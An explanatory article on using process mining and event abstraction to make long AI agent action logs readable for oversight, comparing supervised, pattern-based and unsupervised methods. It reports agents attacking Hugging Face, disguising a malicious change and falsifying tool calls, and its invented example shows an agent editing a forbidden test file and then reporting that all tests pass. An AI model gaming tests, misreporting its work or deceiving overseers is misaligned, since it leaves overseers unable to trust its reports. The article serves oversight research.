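# Process mining and trace abstraction for making long agent action logs readable

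## What is an agent's action log, and what is process mining?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by listing directories, editing files, running programs or searching the web. The model proposes each action, known as a tool call, and the software runs it and records the arguments, the result and usually the time. The agent's action log is the ordered list of these records. Process mining is a family of methods that use such logs to work out how work proceeds. Researchers developed it for company and hospital records, and some have recently begun to apply it to agents. An agent that works for hours can leave thousands of entries, and a method that shortens them by fixed rules would let a person see what the agent did without relying on the agent's own account.

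Agent logs can be too long for even professional investigators to read in full. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The three investigators, two from METR, an AI-testing nonprofit, and one from Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million message-board entries, which contained just over 70,000 distinct messages and files. They sorted the board entries with regular expressions (fixed text patterns) and left most of the transcript reading to AI agents. The agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators noticed only later.

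Process mining grew out of a milder form of the same problem. Business software stores many events across many database tables, and for a long time firms looked only at summary figures, such as average cost or waiting time. In *Process Mining*, an overview of the field, the Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst dates the first research to the late 1990s. The new idea was to follow a process from end to end through its individual events. In 2004 researchers released ProM, an open-source platform with 29 plug-ins. It now has more than 1,500, and there are over 40 competing commercial tools.

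### One run as a log

A small invented run shows what an action log contains. The agent is told to "fix the date bug and leave the tests alone".

| Event | Type of tool call | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | list | the project directory |
| 2 | search | for parse_date |
| 3 | read | dates.py |
| 4 | read | test_dates.py |
| 5 | test | one test fails |
| 6 | edit | dates.py |
| 7 | test | one test fails |
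| 8 | read | dates.py |
| 9 | edit | dates.py |
| 10 | test | one test fails |
| 11 | edit | test_dates.py |
| 12 | test | all tests pass |
| 13 | submit | the finished work |

The first ten events are ordinary debugging. In event 11 the agent changes the test file, which the instruction forbids, and the tests pass only after that.

Process mining has exact terms for the parts of such a record. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025), which applies process mining to a model's reasoning on mathematical questions, defines an event as a tuple e = (c, a, t, d₁, …, dₘ), where c is the case identifier, which ties the event to one instance of the process; a is the activity, or the kind of thing that happened; t is the timestamp; and d₁, …, dₘ are any further attributes. A trace is a finite, non-empty sequence consisting of all the events with the same case identifier.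 An event log is a multiset of traces, so the same trace can occur several times and each occurrence counts.

In a purchasing department the case might be one order and the activity "receive invoice". For an agent, the natural case is one run, from the instruction to the final output, and the natural activity is the type of tool call. Event 6 then has the invented run as its case, "edit" as its activity and dates.py as an attribute. Many methods discard the attributes and keep only the activities in order, a form that van der Aalst calls a simplified event log. The invented run becomes:

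⟨list, search, read, read, test, edit, test, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit⟩

The conversion costs something straight away. Three edits remain in the sequence, and nothing distinguishes the forbidden one.

Each part of this mapping involves a choice, and people who study agents have chosen differently. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a small calculator application, in which several agents shared the work, 290 times on the same formula. They compiled every tool call into one table, with the tool as the activity and the agent as the case, so a trace in their log follows one agent's calls. If the run were the case, a trace would contain the calls of all the agents in that run, including the points where one agent takes over from another. The activity can also be defined in different ways. In *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a method for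 improving agents by studying repeated runs, the nodes of the workflow graph are groups of model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions under which a model works. In the invented log, adding the file name to the activity gives eight kinds of event instead of six.

Timestamps are often missing or too coarse. In a widely used hospital log described in van der Aalst's overview, 85% of the events have the same timestamp as the previous event, because the hospital recorded only a date for many events. The transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. In about 139,000 checks against known times, METR found a median error of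 about 12 seconds, although the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The order of entries is enough to build a trace for one agent that makes one call at a time, but when many agents work in parallel, the order of events across runs depends on their clocks.

Parallel work can also break the assumption that each event belongs to exactly one case. Van der Aalst illustrates this with a log of pizza-making. If each pizza is a case, a single trip to buy ingredients for three pizzas appears three times, which inflates any count of shopping trips. If the kitchen is the case, the steps of different pizzas mix in one trace, and it looks as if a cook repeated a step that each pizza went through once. A message between agents poses the same problem because it belongs to both the sender's run and the reader's. Object-centric event logs, a newer format, let one event refer to any number of objects,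 but classical methods still need someone to pick a single case and flatten the log around it.

### Discovery, conformance checking and abstraction

Process discovery builds a model of a process from an event log, without a prior description of it. The model may be a simple graph or a richer notation such as a Petri net. A Petri net places tokens in positions between activities, and an activity can occur only when every position leading into it holds a token. The net can therefore show that three activities must all happen, in any order, before a fourth can start. Any discovery method also involves a choice about how far to generalise, because an event log holds only examples of behaviour, some of it rare. A model that reproduces every trace exactly is little shorter than the log, but a model becomes nearly uninformative if it generalises so far that it permits almost any sequence.

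Conformance checking compares an event log with a model and lists the differences. If someone wrote the model to say how work ought to proceed, a difference is a possible breach. In purchasing, for example, an invoice that arrives before anyone has requested the purchase signals a compliance problem. A difference only marks unusual behaviour if the model was discovered from the log itself. For an agent, the written model can be as small as one rule taken from the instruction, such as "No edits to test files". Checking that rule singles out event 11, provided that the log still includes the file name. Other methods align a whole trace with a whole model.

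Event abstraction replaces groups of low-level events with fewer, higher-level steps. A person might shorten the invented run to six steps: find the code (events 1 to 4), confirm the failure (5), try a fix (6 and 7), try another (8 to 10), change the test (11 and 12), and submit (13). Process mining needs abstraction because computer systems often record events in much finer detail than people use to think about the work, and a model mined from those events is just as detailed. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in conversations with agents, where each event is a passage of natural language and three differently worded requests for confirmation should count as one activity. It uses a language model to read all the sessions, draw up a shared vocabulary of activities such as "request_confirmation", and label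 each turn using that vocabulary.

That solution is convenient, but when a language model chooses the labels, a reader of the shortened log depends on that model's judgement of what each event was. This matters when the log is used to check an agent. Mechanical abstraction groups and names events with fixed rules or algorithms, so anyone can run the same rules on the same log and trace a step back to its events. However, finding rules that work is hard. In the six steps above, "try a fix" and "change the test" both consist of an edit followed by a test run, so a rule that looks only at the type of tool call gives them the same name.

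### The directly-follows graph

The simplest product of process discovery is the directly-follows graph. Van der Aalst, in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, calls it the baseline approach in most commercial tools. Each type of event becomes a node. An arrow runs from activity a to activity b if some event of type a comes immediately before an event of type b in the same trace, and the number on the arrow counts how often that happens. The invented run has 13 events and so 12 such transitions, which fall on nine distinct arrows:

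| Arrow | Times |
|---|---|
| list → search | 1 |
| search → read | 1 |
| read → read | 1 |
| read → test | 1 |
| read → edit | 1 |
| test → edit | 2 |
| test → read | 1 |
| edit → test | 3 |
| test → submit | 1 |

Tools usually give every trace an artificial start and end, which would add two arrows to this graph. The graph gives a fair first impression of the run. The most frequent transitions are between editing and testing, as expected in debugging, and the agent tested after every edit.

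The graph is weaker as a record of what happened. It stores only pairs of adjacent steps, so it permits routes that no run took. For example, a reader can follow the arrows from list to search, read, test and submit without passing through an edit, although the agent edited files three times. The reader also can't tell from the numbers that the second "test → edit" led to the edit of the test file. Labels that include the file name would separate the two kinds of edit, but the graph would then need eight nodes and 11 arrows for the same 12 transitions, so it would hardly summarize the log.

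More runs make this worse, because agents may not do things in the same order. Suppose a second run differs from the first only in reading test_dates.py before dates.py. With file names in the labels, the joint graph gains three arrows, for 14 in all, and two of its arrows now form a loop between the two reading steps. An agent seems to have gone back and forth between the files, though this happened in neither run. The loop between editing and testing shows real repetition, but it looks the same as the false one. The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of event types, from 36 for the six types here to 900 for thirty, and more of them appear in the graph as the order of steps varies.

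Van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, measured the effect on a process he had designed with only seven activities. The process began with a request and ended with archiving. Between them, three independent branches could proceed in any order: a choice between two ways of paying, a confirmation, and a loop of sending information and notifying about changes. He simulated 10,000 cases, which produced 1,159 different sequences, the most common of which occurred 96 times. The directly-follows graph of this log was almost fully connected and showed none of the structure he had designed. Practitioners call such diagrams spaghetti. Three other discovery methods, whose notations can represent parallel branches, recovered a model equivalent to the original from the same log, so the problem was the graph rather than the data.

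The usual remedy in commercial software is a slider that hides rare activities and arrows. Van der Aalst thinks this misleads readers most. In one of his examples, 500 cases follow the sequence a, b, c, with one day between activities, and another 500 go directly from a to c in ten days. Removing b from the log and rebuilding the graph correctly shows that c follows a in all 1,000 cases, after six days on average. Most tools instead delete b from the finished graph, which leaves an arrow from a to c with 500 cases and a delay of ten days, wrongly suggesting that only half of the cases got from a to c. He also simplified the graph of his simulated process as far as two leading products allowed, and they produced different diagrams, both misleading.

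He considers it safer to filter out entire rare sequences, because the reader at least knows that the picture covers only common behaviour. That is still a serious limit for overseeing agents. He notes that the uncommon cases in business logs are also the likely source of most compliance problems, and a run in which the agent rewrites a test may well be uncommon too.

Some evidence suggests that agents' logs are more orderly than all this implies. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines, built on the directly-follows relation, from the traces of language-model agents. Its method runs in milliseconds, has no settings to tune, and can help predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail. The paper concludes that agents have a compact structure despite their apparent complexity. This is encouraging for monitoring software, but it doesn't settle whether people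 can read the state machines. If a state machine's graph permits some sequences that never occurred, a program can still predict the next call nearly as well, but a person who reads the graph as a record of a run can be badly misled.

### Three records of the same run

A reader could consult three records to learn what happened in the invented run. The raw log holds all 13 events, with the full text of every file the agent read and every test report. Its completeness makes it tiring to use even at this size, and the logs of real coding agents are longer. A mechanically shortened log has fewer lines, all derived from the raw log by fixed rules or algorithms. The agent's own account is whatever the agent writes about its work, including its final summary and its recorded reasoning.

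The account is by far the easiest to read. In this case it might be: "Fixed the date parsing in dates.py. All tests now pass." The second sentence is true, and someone who reads only the account has no reason to ask why the last test now passes. The reason is in event 11 of the raw log. Whether it is also in the shortened log depends on the rules used to shorten it, especially whether those rules take file names into account.

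One obvious way to make a raw log readable is to have a second language model summarise it, which is largely what the Hugging Face investigators did. Their transcripts contained the agents' reasoning along with their actions, and METR found that the analysing model often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case an agent had given a malicious change an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make the deception plain. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, describes the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The analysing model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and METR thinks different prompts would have reduced some of the problems, so other model-written summaries may not have the same flaws. A rule that counts edits to test files cannot adopt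 an agent's point of view, because the agent's reasoning is not part of its input.

Rules depend on the entries being true. The software writes the log, but some of the text in it comes from the agent, such as file names and descriptions of changes, so a rule that copies this text into a shortened log also copies part of the agent's own account. Entries can also be false, and METR estimates that agents deliberately falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but they concede that a sufficiently successful falsification might leave no sign in the transcript.

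## How are events grouped when the steps are known in advance?

The six-step version of the invented run depended on someone who already knew what debugging looks like. Supervised event abstraction turns that knowledge into a procedure that a computer can apply to every run. A person supplies the knowledge as labelled examples, a small model of each step, or limits on which events may share a group. Methods that look for recurring groups without this help often produce groups that are hard to name. Researchers developed the supervised methods on hospital, office and household records, and none of the studies described here used an agent's log.

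### Learning from labelled examples

A fixed table that assigns each type of event to one step fails when the same type of event can belong to different steps. Tax and Sidorova (2016), in *Event Abstraction for Process Mining using Supervised Learning Techniques*, give the example of a home with sensors on the furniture. Someone who opens the cabinet of dishes and cups may be about to eat or take medicine, and only the surrounding events show which. Their method trains a statistical model on traces in which every event already has a step label, then uses the model to label the remaining traces.

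The model is a linear-chain conditional random field, which researchers also use to label the words in a sentence. For a sequence of events x, it gives each possible sequence of labels y a probability:

p(y | x) = (1 / Z(x)) · exp( Σₜ Σₖ λₖ fₖ(t, yₜ₋₁, yₜ, x) )

The index t runs over the positions in the trace. Each feature fₖ is a number computed from the events, the label at position t and the label just before it. Training sets the weights λₖ, and Z(x) scales the results so that the probabilities of all label sequences sum to one. Because the formula includes the previous label, the model can learn that a step usually lasts for several events.

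The features come from whatever fields the log contains. One kind measures how often, in the labelled traces, a sequence of event names ended in an event with a given label. The method builds similar features from the people or roles recorded with the events. For timestamps, it fits a mixture of bell curves to the times of day, week or month at which each label occurs, because a step may be common in the morning and evening but rare in between. If the log records when an activity starts and ends, its duration is also a feature. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so the model uses only a small part of these features.

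Once every event has a label, the method collapses each unbroken series of identical labels into one step with a start and an end.

Tax and Sidorova scored the predicted sequence of steps by its edit distance from the true one. They divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. On real data from a smart home, where each trace covered one day and the model was tested only on days left out of training, the average score was 0.70, or roughly three corrections for every ten steps. On a synthetic log of a digital photocopier, the score was 0.97, and the model made no mistakes on the 7,570 events that could have belonged to either of two steps.

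The smart home is a more relevant test than the photocopier log, which came from a fixed process model and so probably has a far more regular order than an agent's log. In the smart home, a score of 0.70 was enough for process discovery to recover the resident's routine of breakfast, shower and leaving for work, which was not visible in the raw sensor events. That score would be too low for a record of what one agent did on one occasion.

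The design can also hide unusual or repeated actions from whoever oversees the agent. The model gives every event a label from the existing list, so even an event unlike anything in the training traces is labelled as a familiar step. If nobody labelled test-file edits as a separate step, event 11 of the invented run would probably become part of another fix. If an agent tries two fixes in a row without reading anything in between, the collapsing rule reduces them to one in the shortened log.

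Labelling every event by hand is slow, and later work has tried to avoid it. *Event Abstraction for Enterprise Collaboration Systems to Support Social Process Mining* (Blatt, Delfmann and Schubert, 2023) studies software in which employees share files and edit wiki pages. The software's log has more than 250 types of event, and uploading one file can produce separate entries for the file's creation, its addition to a collection and a notification setting. For three months the researchers recorded users' clicks alongside the system's log. The clicks gave the true sequence of activities, but they weren't linked to particular log entries.

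The training algorithm therefore assigns each log entry to the nearest click by the same user within a time limit, and counts how often each sequence of entries accompanies each activity. To shorten a new log, the method moves a time window along the entries and picks the activity whose known sequences best resemble those in the window, favoring sequences that were common in training. It drops entries that resemble no known sequence as "ghost" events. On a system with more than 3,000 users, the method reached up to 96% accuracy on a similar edit-distance measure.

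An agent's operator could use the same approach only if they also had a step-level record of the same runs. The easiest record to get would be the agent's running commentary, but the labels would then depend on the agent's own account. A person could avoid that problem by watching a sample of runs and noting down the steps, which would take some hours.

### Matching events to a small model of each step

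*From Low-Level Events to Activities* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2016) proposed pattern-based abstraction, in which an expert writes an activity pattern for each step. The pattern is a small process model of the events that one execution of the step should leave in the log. Earlier supervised methods had instead required a model of the whole process, which is hard to write for work with no fixed order.

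The case study used a digital whiteboard in the observation unit of a Norwegian hospital, connected to the patients' call buttons. The pattern for a shift change begins when the nurse responsible for a patient changes. The new nurse presses a button in the patient's room within 30 minutes, then presses again on leaving to reset the signal. The pattern for an alarm begins when the patient calls. A nurse makes the first press within ten minutes of the call and the second on leaving. A simple handover consists only of a change of nurse. A button press can therefore belong to a shift change or an alarm, and a change of nurse can belong to a shift change or a handover.

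The method has three stages after the patterns are ready:

1. The expert combines the patterns into one model that states which steps may follow each other, repeat, exclude each other or overlap. In the hospital, a shift change and an alarm for the same patient could come in either order but not at the same time, because each patient has one responsible nurse. A handover could happen during either.
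2. An algorithm aligns each trace with the combined model. It pairs events with pattern steps of the same type, in order. An event can also remain without a pattern step, and a pattern step can remain without an event. Each such gap is a deviation with a cost, and the algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total.
3. The method writes a new log from the alignment. The opening event of a matched pattern becomes the start of the step and the closing event becomes its end.

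An event that fits no pattern gets no entry in the new log. The method in *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) likewise keeps only events aligned to a pattern step that marks a point in a high-level activity, such as its start or end. Dropping unmatched events makes sense if they are noise, as they often are in a hospital database. In an agent log, they may be the events an operator most needs to see.

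An expected event can also be missing from the log. Suppose the hospital log shows a patient's call and the nurse's arrival, but no second button press. The optimal alignment may still be a complete alarm with one event missing. The method then adds an end to the alarm and gives it the time of a neighbouring event. This is sensible for hospital statistics, since the nurse did leave the room eventually. In an agent log, the same repair could produce a completed "try a fix" when the agent edited a file but never ran the tests.

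The hospital log had about 286,000 events from 8,487 patient visits. The method used 18 patterns to reduce it to 103,027 executions of recognisable activities. The patterns were based on information about the whiteboard and interviews with an expert who had observed the nurses at work. The fit between the log and the combined model was 0.91 out of 1, and Mannhardt and colleagues report that 9% of the events did not match. Keeping those events as separate lines would have made the new log about a quarter longer.

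With the shortened log, analysts could answer questions that they could not answer with the raw one. It contained 24,228 simple handovers but only 405 shift changes with a recorded visit, so nurses either rarely visited the patient at shift changes or rarely pressed the button when they did. It also showed that nurses who signalled their presence when answering a call spent 7.3 minutes on average, while those who did not spent 1.5, perhaps because they skipped the button for minor tasks. An expert from the hospital said that the analysis went beyond the usual reports. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of an analysis of many visits, and it does not show whether readers can understand a single trace.

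The researchers also measured how often each pattern lacked one of its expected events. The rate was close to zero for most patterns, but it was 17% for calls in which a nurse asked for assistance. The researchers had assumed that a patient's alarm always came first, but nurses could press the assistance button without one. Checking these rates can therefore reveal errors in the patterns.

*Guided Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2018) extends the method by letting users set the penalty for each kind of deviation. It also checks the discovered model by replacing each step with its pattern and comparing the expanded model with the original log. In *Discovering Hierarchical Process Models* (Begicheva, Lomazova and Nesterov, 2023), a person decides beforehand which events belong to which step. The resulting model keeps both levels, but shows only the steps until a reader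 unfolds one to see the events inside it. A shortened agent log should also let readers unfold its steps.

### The invented run with two patterns

Two patterns are enough to shorten the invented run:

- **Investigate:** one or more list, search or read events.
- **Try a fix:** an edit to the source file, followed by a test run.

"Investigate" covers events 1 to 4 and event 8. "Try a fix" covers events 6 and 7, and events 9 and 10. Events 5, 11, 12 and 13 belong to no step, so the published rule would remove them, including the forbidden edit and the only test run that passed. The log would then read "investigate, try a fix, investigate, try a fix".

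The obvious remedy is to add a rule that copies every unmatched event into the new log unchanged. The 13 events then become eight entries:

| Entry | Events | Line in the shortened log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | investigate |
| 2 | 5 | test: one test fails |
| 3 | 6–7 | try a fix |
| 4 | 8 | investigate |
| 5 | 9–10 | try a fix |
| 6 | 11 | edit: test_dates.py |
| 7 | 12 | test: all tests pass |
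| 8 | 13 | submit: the finished work |

This is longer than the six steps a person might write, but the edit to the test file is now one line in eight instead of one in 13, so a reader who knows the instruction is very unlikely to miss it.

The result depends on details of the matching that are easy to get wrong. Suppose that every deviation adds a penalty of 1 and that the log records "edit" as the event type and the file name only as an attribute. The 2018 version of the method can match an event to a pattern step even if an attribute has the wrong value, and counts this as a deviation. Leaving events 11 and 12 unmatched adds a penalty of 2. Treating them as a third "try a fix" with the wrong file adds only 1, so the algorithm chooses that match and groups the forbidden edit under a routine step. The error rate for "try a fix" would rise to one in six, but that rate covers all the fixes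 together and doesn't show which one contains the forbidden edit.

If "edit source" and "edit test" are separate types of event, the algorithm can no longer make this mistake, because it pairs events only with pattern steps of the same type. Some ambiguity remains, because the grouping in the table leaves four events unmatched, for a total cost of 4, and other groupings have the same cost. The algorithm could pair the edit in event 9 with the tests in event 12, which would leave events 10 and 11 unmatched in the middle of a fix. It could also account for event 12 by assuming an edit to the source file that is missing from the log. Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their first version, which chooses arbitrarily when a sequence fits two patterns perfectly.

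An operator can rule these cases out by requiring the events of a step to be adjacent and by forbidding pattern steps without events. An alignment algorithm is then hardly necessary, because a program can read the trace from left to right, take the longest match for either pattern and copy everything else. This is fast and always gives the eight entries above. Alignment took an hour on the hospital log, whose traces averaged 34 events. An agent's trace can be far longer, and Mannhardt and colleagues warn that aligning very long traces takes a lot of computing resources.

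The simple matcher is worse at recognising steps whose events are mixed with others. If an agent edits the source file, reads another file and then runs the tests, the matcher doesn't recognise a fix and prints the edit and the test run separately. This seems a good trade-off for oversight, because the log is longer than it needs to be but nothing is missing from it.

### Limits on groups instead of descriptions of steps

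A user may know what an acceptable grouping looks like without being able to describe each step. *GECCO* (Rebmann, Weidlich and van der Aa, 2021) lets the user set constraints on the groups, and an optimiser then chooses them. In the paper's running example, a clerk receives and checks a request, a manager accepts or rejects it, and a clerk then informs the customer and archives the file. To see how work passes between clerk and manager, the user requires each group to contain events from only one role. GECCO returns four groups: the clerk's opening tasks, acceptance, rejection, and the clerk's closing tasks.

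Other constraints can limit the number of groups, keep two types of event in separate groups, or force them into the same one. Constraints can also apply to each execution of a group, for example by requiring that it cost at most $500 or that no more than ten minutes pass between consecutive events.

Among the groupings that satisfy the constraints, GECCO picks the one with the smallest distance from the original log. For one group g, the distance is the average, over all its executions ξ in the log, of

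interrupts(ξ) / |ξ| + missing(ξ, g) / |g| + 1 / |g|

The numerator of the first term counts the events from outside the execution that fall between its first and last events, and |ξ| is the number of events in the execution. The second term is the share of the group's event types that the execution lacks. The last term favours larger groups, because without it the best solution would be to group nothing. The distance of a whole grouping is the sum of the distances of its groups.

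For example, in a log with the single trace ⟨a, b, c, d, e⟩, a and b each have a distance of 1 when left separate, for a total of 2. As a group, they have no interruptions and nothing missing, so their distance is 1/2. Grouping a with e adds three interruptions, divided by two events, so the distance is 3/2 + 1/2 = 2, the same as leaving them separate. Grouping therefore lowers the total distance for neighbours but not for events at opposite ends of the trace.

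GECCO first collects candidate groups that meet the constraints. It can check every possible group, but the number of possible groups doubles with each additional event type and reaches almost 17 million for 24 types. A faster version mainly considers groups of events that lie along a path in the directly-follows graph. A standard optimiser then selects candidates so that every event type belongs to exactly one group and the total distance is as small as possible.

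Rebmann and colleagues tested GECCO on 121 problems, built from 13 public event logs and ten sets of constraints. GECCO's exhaustive search found a valid grouping for 78% of them. It solved every problem with some of the looser sets but only 23% with the strictest combination. If no valid grouping exists, GECCO returns the original log and indicates which constraints caused the failure. When the search succeeded, it cut the number of event types by 63% on average and a standard measure of the resulting process model's complexity by 57%, in about 130 minutes. The fastest version took 49 minutes and cut them by 56% and 50%.

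In a case study on loan applications, the log had 24 event types and its directly-follows graph had 160 arrows. The researchers required each group to contain events from only one of the bank's three computer systems, and GECCO reduced the log to seven activities with a clear main sequence. Without this constraint, some groups mixed events from all three systems, which hid how the systems interacted. These results show that constraints produce smaller and better-organised diagrams, but the researchers did not test whether people understood the diagrams better. Somebody also still has to replace names such as "O_Activity 1" with meaningful ones.

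A more basic limitation of GECCO for an agent's log is that it groups types of event, not individual events. If "test" shares a group with "edit source", then every test run belongs to that group, including event 5, which came before any edit, and event 12, which came after the forbidden edit, so no constraint can produce the eight entries in the table. But if "edit test" is a separate type, the user can forbid it from joining any group, and event 11 will remain visible however the optimiser groups the rest. This is useful because the user only needs to know which events must not disappear.

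### Who writes the patterns, and how long they last

The hospital's 42 types of event required 18 patterns, interviews and at least one corrected assumption. A coding agent with a dozen tools might need fewer patterns, and the developers of the software that runs it already know what each tool does. A general tool that runs any command is often harder to handle. If the log records only "run command", a reader can tell almost nothing about the work, so someone must first write rules that classify each command by its text, as running tests, searching files or deleting them. Sorting a coding agent's events into broad phases also requires such rules.

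Mannhardt and colleagues note that patterns can come from the questions an analyst wants to answer as well as from knowledge of the work. An operator who copies unmatched events into the shortened log could therefore write patterns only for routine work and leave events that deserve attention unmatched. The operator then doesn't have to anticipate every kind of misconduct, because any event the patterns don't describe stays in the log. The agent should not write the patterns, since it would then be deciding which of its own actions readers no longer see.

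Broad patterns shorten the log more, but they can group events that don't belong together. If "try a fix" matched an edit to any file, events 11 and 12 would be counted as a third fix and the log would shrink from eight entries to seven. Begicheva and colleagues warn that methods that detect steps from patterns of behaviour in a log may similarly merge unrelated events merely because one follows the other.

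Patterns also go out of date. Blatt and colleagues assume that a system's logging behaviour will not change over time, so that one period of observation can serve for years of logs. Agents' tools may change much more often, because developers can add or rename one whenever they update the software. The methods react to a new type of event in very different ways:

| Method | What a person supplies | What happens to an event of a new type |
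|---|---|---|
| Sequence labelling (Tax and Sidorova) | Traces with a label on every event | It receives one of the old labels |
| Matching to recorded clicks (Blatt and colleagues) | A parallel record of activities | It can disappear as a "ghost" event |
| Patterns, as published (Mannhardt and colleagues) | A small model of each step | It disappears |
| Patterns that copy unmatched events | A small model of each step | It appears unchanged |
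| GECCO (Rebmann and colleagues) | Constraints on groups | It joins a group when the optimiser runs again, and other groups may change |

Suppose an update renames the invented agent's "edit" tool to "patch". With patterns that copy unmatched events, "try a fix" no longer matches anything, and the shortened log grows from eight entries to ten. The share of events that the patterns group falls from nine in 13 to five in 13. An operator who tracks that share across runs would notice the drop at once and could repair the pattern by changing one word. With a sequence labeller, the operator would get no such warning by default, because it labels every event whether or not it has seen the type before. Repairing it also takes more work, since someone has to label new traces and retrain the model.

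## How are steps found when nobody has defined them?

Unsupervised event abstraction looks for steps in the log itself, so nobody has to label events or write patterns first. An algorithm still needs some sign that events belong together. Researchers have used pauses between events, event types that often occur close together, short sequences that recur, and loops. They developed these methods for the logs of people, machines and business software, and some of the signs mean something different in an agent's log.

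### Cutting the log at pauses

People tend to stop between tasks, so a long gap in a log of human work often marks the end of one. *From Low-Level Events to Activities: A Session-Based Approach* (De Leoni and Dündar, 2019) uses these gaps to split a log into sessions. The user sets a threshold, and a new session starts whenever the time between one event and the next reaches it. With a threshold of 5, events at times 1, 3, 4, 10 and 13 form two sessions, split at the gap between 4 and 10.

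The method then turns each session into a vector with one number for each type of event in the log. In the frequency-based version, the number is how often that type occurs in the session. In the duration-based version, it is the average time an event of that type lasts, measured up to the start of the next event. A standard clustering algorithm groups sessions with similar vectors, and each cluster becomes one kind of step. In the new log, a start event and an end event with the cluster's name replace each session.

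A person names each cluster by looking at a heat map, in which each column is a cluster and each row is an event type. A darker red means that the event type is more dominant in the cluster's average session. If nobody with the right knowledge is available, the cluster is named after its dominant event type, or after several types joined together.

The first case study used a log of 335,655 events in 2,624 traces from werk.nl, a website where a Dutch government institute helps unemployed people find work. De Leoni and Dündar set the threshold to 15 minutes because the site ends a session after that time. They used durations because a 30-minute visit to a page should count for more than three one-minute visits. The model produced from the raw log had been too tangled to read. The new model showed that visitors typically began with the home page and the tasks the institute had set them, then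 searched for jobs or updated their details. One person at the institute called it "the most understandable analysis of the web-site behavior that I have seen".

The researchers compared two clustering algorithms. K-means assigns every session to one of a fixed number of clusters, in this case ten. DBSCAN finds dense groups of similar sessions and excludes isolated ones as outliers. Fitness measures how much of the log the resulting model can reproduce, and precision measures how well the model excludes behaviour that never occurred.

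| Clustering of the werk.nl sessions | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| DBSCAN, outliers removed | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| DBSCAN, outliers moved to the nearest cluster | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Moving the outliers is reasonable for a diagram of typical visits, and it clearly improved the model. It would be a mistake for overseeing an agent, because the sessions unlike any others are the ones most worth reading, and moving them gives them an ordinary name. An operator could list them separately instead.

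The second case study covered 832 building permit applications in a Dutch municipality, with 304 event types. A threshold of eight hours put each day's work in one session, and clustering reduced the log to ten kinds of step. The model's fitness was 0.79, but the software never finished calculating its precision. The shorter log also made it possible to compare employees. One step, named for the activity of entering the date a confirmation was sent, occurred in 67% of one employee's cases and 13.7% of the other cases.

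### What a pause means in an agent's log

An agent doesn't go home in the evening. The gaps in its log come mostly from waiting, either for the model to produce the next call or for a tool to finish. Suppose that each test in the invented run takes 40 seconds, every other event takes three, and the threshold is 30 seconds. The result depends on which time the log records:

| Time in the log | Sessions (event numbers) |
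|---|---|
| Start of each event | 1–5, 6–7, 8–10, 11–12, 13 |
| End of each event | 1–4, 5–6, 7–9, 10–11, 12–13 |
| Both, counting only the time between events | 1–13 |

The sessions in the first row sensibly separate the search for the fault, the two fixes, the change to the test file and the submission, but only because the tests happen to be slow and come at the end of each attempt. If the log records when events end, every cut moves forward by one event, and the forbidden edit shares a session with the failed test before it. If the tests took five seconds, there would be no cuts. A 35-second delay at the company that hosts the model would add a cut in the middle of an attempt, so the same work could produce different steps when the host is busy.

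An operator could subtract each tool's running time and look only at how long the model took to respond. A slow response may mean that the agent was changing its plan or that it was writing a long file. Waits for a person's reply or approval are probably better places to divide the log into steps, and a program can find them without a time threshold because the log contains the request.

Good cuts also don't guarantee good clusters. In the first row, sessions 6–7 and 11–12 each contain one edit and one test, so their frequency vectors are identical and any clustering algorithm puts them in the same cluster. Adding file names to the event types separates them, but only slightly. The first fix and the forbidden edit to the test file are then √2 (about 1.41) apart, while the two ordinary fixes are 1 apart because the second fix begins with a read. Whether the forbidden edit gets its own cluster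 depends on the algorithm's settings and on the other runs in the log.

Durations don't work for the invented run. The method has no way to measure how long the last event of a session lasts, so it uses the average duration of events of the same type that weren't last. Every test in the invented run ends a session, so there are no test durations to average.

### Grouping types of event that occur close together

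*Fuzzy Mining* (Günther and van der Aalst, 2007) groups events by simplifying the process map. It compares a good process map to a road map, which merges the houses of a city into one shape and omits bicycle paths. The method scores each type of event and each arrow for significance (how important it is), and each arrow also for correlation (how closely related its two events are). It keeps whatever is highly significant, merges less significant events into clusters if they are highly correlated, and removes them if they are not.

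The simplest measure of significance is frequency. Günther and van der Aalst warn that frequency can mislead, for example when a system records a routine save after every five activities. A second measure therefore gives higher scores to points where a process splits or merges. The method can measure correlation by closeness in time, whether the same person did the work, similarity of names (such as "open valve13" and "close valve13"), or shared data fields and values. Users choose how to combine these measures.

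Fuzzy mining also tries to remove false loops, like the one that appears in a directly-follows graph when two runs read the same files in different orders. When arrows connect two activities A and B in both directions, it calculates the relative significance of each:

rel(A, B) = ½ · sig(A, B) / Σ sig(A, X) + ½ · sig(A, B) / Σ sig(X, B)

The first sum covers all arrows that leave A, and the second covers all arrows that enter B. If both directions score above one threshold, the method keeps both arrows as a real loop. Otherwise, if the scores differ by more than a second threshold, it treats the weaker arrow as an exception and deletes it. If the scores are similar, it treats the activities as having no fixed order and deletes both arrows.

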